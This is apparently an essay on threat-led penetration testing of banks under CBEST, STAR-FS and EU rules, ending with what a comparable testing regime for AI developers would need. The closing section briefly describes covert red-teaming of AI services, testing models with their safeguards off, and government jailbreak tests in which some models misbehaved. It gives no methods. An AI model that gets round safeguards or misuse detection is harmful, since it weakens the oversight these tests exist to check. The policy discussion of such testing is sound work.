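Comparing the two British schemes could show how much supervision matters, but only if the firms were similar. CBEST is for the most important institutions and STAR-FS for a wider group, so a difference in findings might only reflect the size of the firms. The regulators could randomly assign 40 medium-sized firms, half to each scheme, and compare what the firms left out of scope, how often the testers reached their targets, and how many repairs were complete a year later.

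### What the published findings show

The British regulators publish an anonymised summary of CBEST findings each year. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which the regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. Testers got in or moved around because firms used weak passwords, kept passwords in spreadsheets or had not updated their software. Some help desks barely checked who was calling. Networks were not properly segmented, and alarms were badly tuned.

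These are ordinary faults, and the firms are among the most closely supervised in the country. Such firms probably buy a good deal of routine testing, so the findings support the complaint that it leaves basic problems in place. The techniques in the summary are mostly deception and stolen passwords, so an attacker might not have needed even the one zero-day that Meer argues would defeat most clients.

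The figure of 469 is not very informative, because it may count both finding an employee's name and job online and taking over an administrator's account as successful tactics. The summary does not give the number of failed attempts, so the defenders may have stopped almost none of the attempts or nearly all of them. It also omits how often the testers reached their final targets and how often they needed help.

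The summaries also do not show whether CBEST makes firms safer. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024) lists much the same weaknesses as the 2025 edition. This could mean that the tests change nothing, but if different firms took part each year, repairs made by the first group would not have affected the second group's results.

The scores for threat intelligence (how well firms collect and use information about attackers) have the same problem. Day-to-day intelligence work was among the weakest areas in 2024 and the strongest in 2025. The 2025 scores started as self-assessments, which the outside intelligence company is supposed to challenge, and the firms may again have been different from those in 2024.

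The regulators could get a comparison group with little extra work, because they can't test everyone at once. If they planned to test 26 firms over two years, they could draw lots to decide which 13 go first. Before the second group's turn, testers could ring the help desks of all 26 with the same story and count how many in each group reset the password. With only 13 firms in each group, only a large difference would be detectable, and the result would cover just one kind of weakness, but it would still be better evidence than anything in the published summaries.

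### Objections

The ECB says threat-led tests aren't run more often than about every three years because of their cost and the resources they require. European rules require at least a manager and two testers. If all three worked full time for 12 weeks, they would put in 1,440 hours, or 36 times the retailer's 40. At the average American tester's pay of $60 an hour, wages alone would come to about $86,000. The testing firm's margin, the intelligence company and the bank's own staff would add to that. A large bank can afford it, and banks that share systems can sometimes share a test.

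The long interval is a more serious weakness than the price. If a flaw appears at a random moment and tests take place every three years, each with an 80% chance of finding it, the flaw stays open for 27 months on average. A commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* similarly objects that CBESTs are "limited point in time assessments" that should add to a firm's own testing. The regulators would probably agree, since they don't offer CBEST as a replacement for routine tests.

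Qualified testers are also scarce. The European rules require a manager with five years' experience, testers with two years each, and at least five references from earlier work. Because a bank may not find such people, the European Commission lets it hire others in exceptional cases if it deals with the added risk. If many banks need the exception, the standard will fall without anyone having decided to lower it. The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change testers between tests, and will question those that do not. Changing testers brings in new methods and makes it harder for a firm to keep a friendly tester, but it requires enough good testers.

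Attacking live systems can crash them, and a crash at a payment system would affect people who never agreed to a test. The control team can halt the attack at any time, and the testers must carry insurance and may not interrupt a critical service on purpose. CBEST testers must stop once they reach a position from which they could do serious damage. These precautions are sensible, but the 2024 and 2025 summaries do not include the number of tests that disrupted a service, so outsiders cannot judge how well the precautions work.

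The schemes also cover few firms. Thirteen tests in a year leave out nearly all of the financial sector, as well as shops like our retailer. The defence is that the tested institutions should come first because a failure at one of them would hurt everyone else. STAR-FS extends the method to more firms, and the rest can learn from the summaries what to look for.

Finally, almost nobody outside the authority learns how a particular bank did. Publishing its weaknesses would help criminals, and a bank that expected publicity would have more reason to narrow the test. But the secrecy also protects an authority that has let a weak bank carry on for years. Regulators could reduce this problem without naming any bank by publishing how many targets testers pursued in a year, how many they reached, how often they needed a leg-up, and how many of the previous year's repairs were late.

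### What an AI counterpart would need

A government that wanted to test AI developers in this way would need an authority that can choose which developers to test, reject a scope that is too narrow and require repairs. Financial regulators can do this because a bank needs their permission to operate, but most AI developers need no such permission. The closest power is in the EU's AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts. The Commission can do this when other information is insufficient or a serious risk appears, but the Act does not set up regular tests.

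The authority would also need intelligence on how people misuse AI. A bank's intelligence company can study decades of fraud and break-ins, but much of the evidence about AI misuse is in developers' records of what banned users tried to do. A test of one developer would be better if it drew on its competitors' records, which they might share more readily with an authority than with each other.

For the worst dangers, there may be little information about past attacks to collect. There is no long list of attacks with AI-designed weapons, for example. The European rules allow only one speculative attack in a test, but a test of catastrophic AI risks would have to consist largely of speculative attacks. Such a test would therefore depend more on the authority's judgement, and the developer could more easily dismiss a result as unrealistic.

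The testers would need deep access, including the ability to work with some safeguards switched off. They would also need to attack without the defenders' knowledge, which AI testing seldom includes. An AI developer has people and software that look for misuse and ban accounts. Testers could open ordinary accounts, spend 12 weeks trying to get help with a cyberattack, and see whether anyone noticed. Only a few people at the developer would know about the test. Testing the finished model alone would not show how well the developer detects misuse and bans accounts.

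Speed would be a problem. A 65-week process could end after the developer had replaced the model being tested, and a test every three years would miss several models altogether. A slow, thorough test is better suited to the developer's monitoring, security and incident handling, which last longer than any one model. The authority would still need a quicker check for each new release.

Government AI institutes did some of this in 2025 and 2026, but without a regulator's legal power. Their tests of unreleased models were voluntary for developers. AISI's hacking tests in July 2026 also depended on developers' cooperation, because they required models without the usual filters.

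| | Large bank under DORA | AI developer tested by a government institute |
|---|---|---|
| Can it refuse the test? | No | Yes, if the test needs special access |
| Who settles the scope? | The bank proposes, and the authority approves | The institute and the developer, by agreement |
| Do its defenders know? | No | Usually, since the developer supplies the access |
| Must it plan repairs? | Yes, for every finding | No, though developers have fixed problems |
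| What does the public learn? | Little or nothing about a particular bank | Sometimes the name of the model and the results |

The institutes do better than the financial regulators on the last point. AISI named the models that misbehaved in July. It has also compared how much expert effort it took to jailbreak different models, a measure of progress that the CBEST summaries lack. But unlike a bank, a developer that disliked such publicity could decline the next test.
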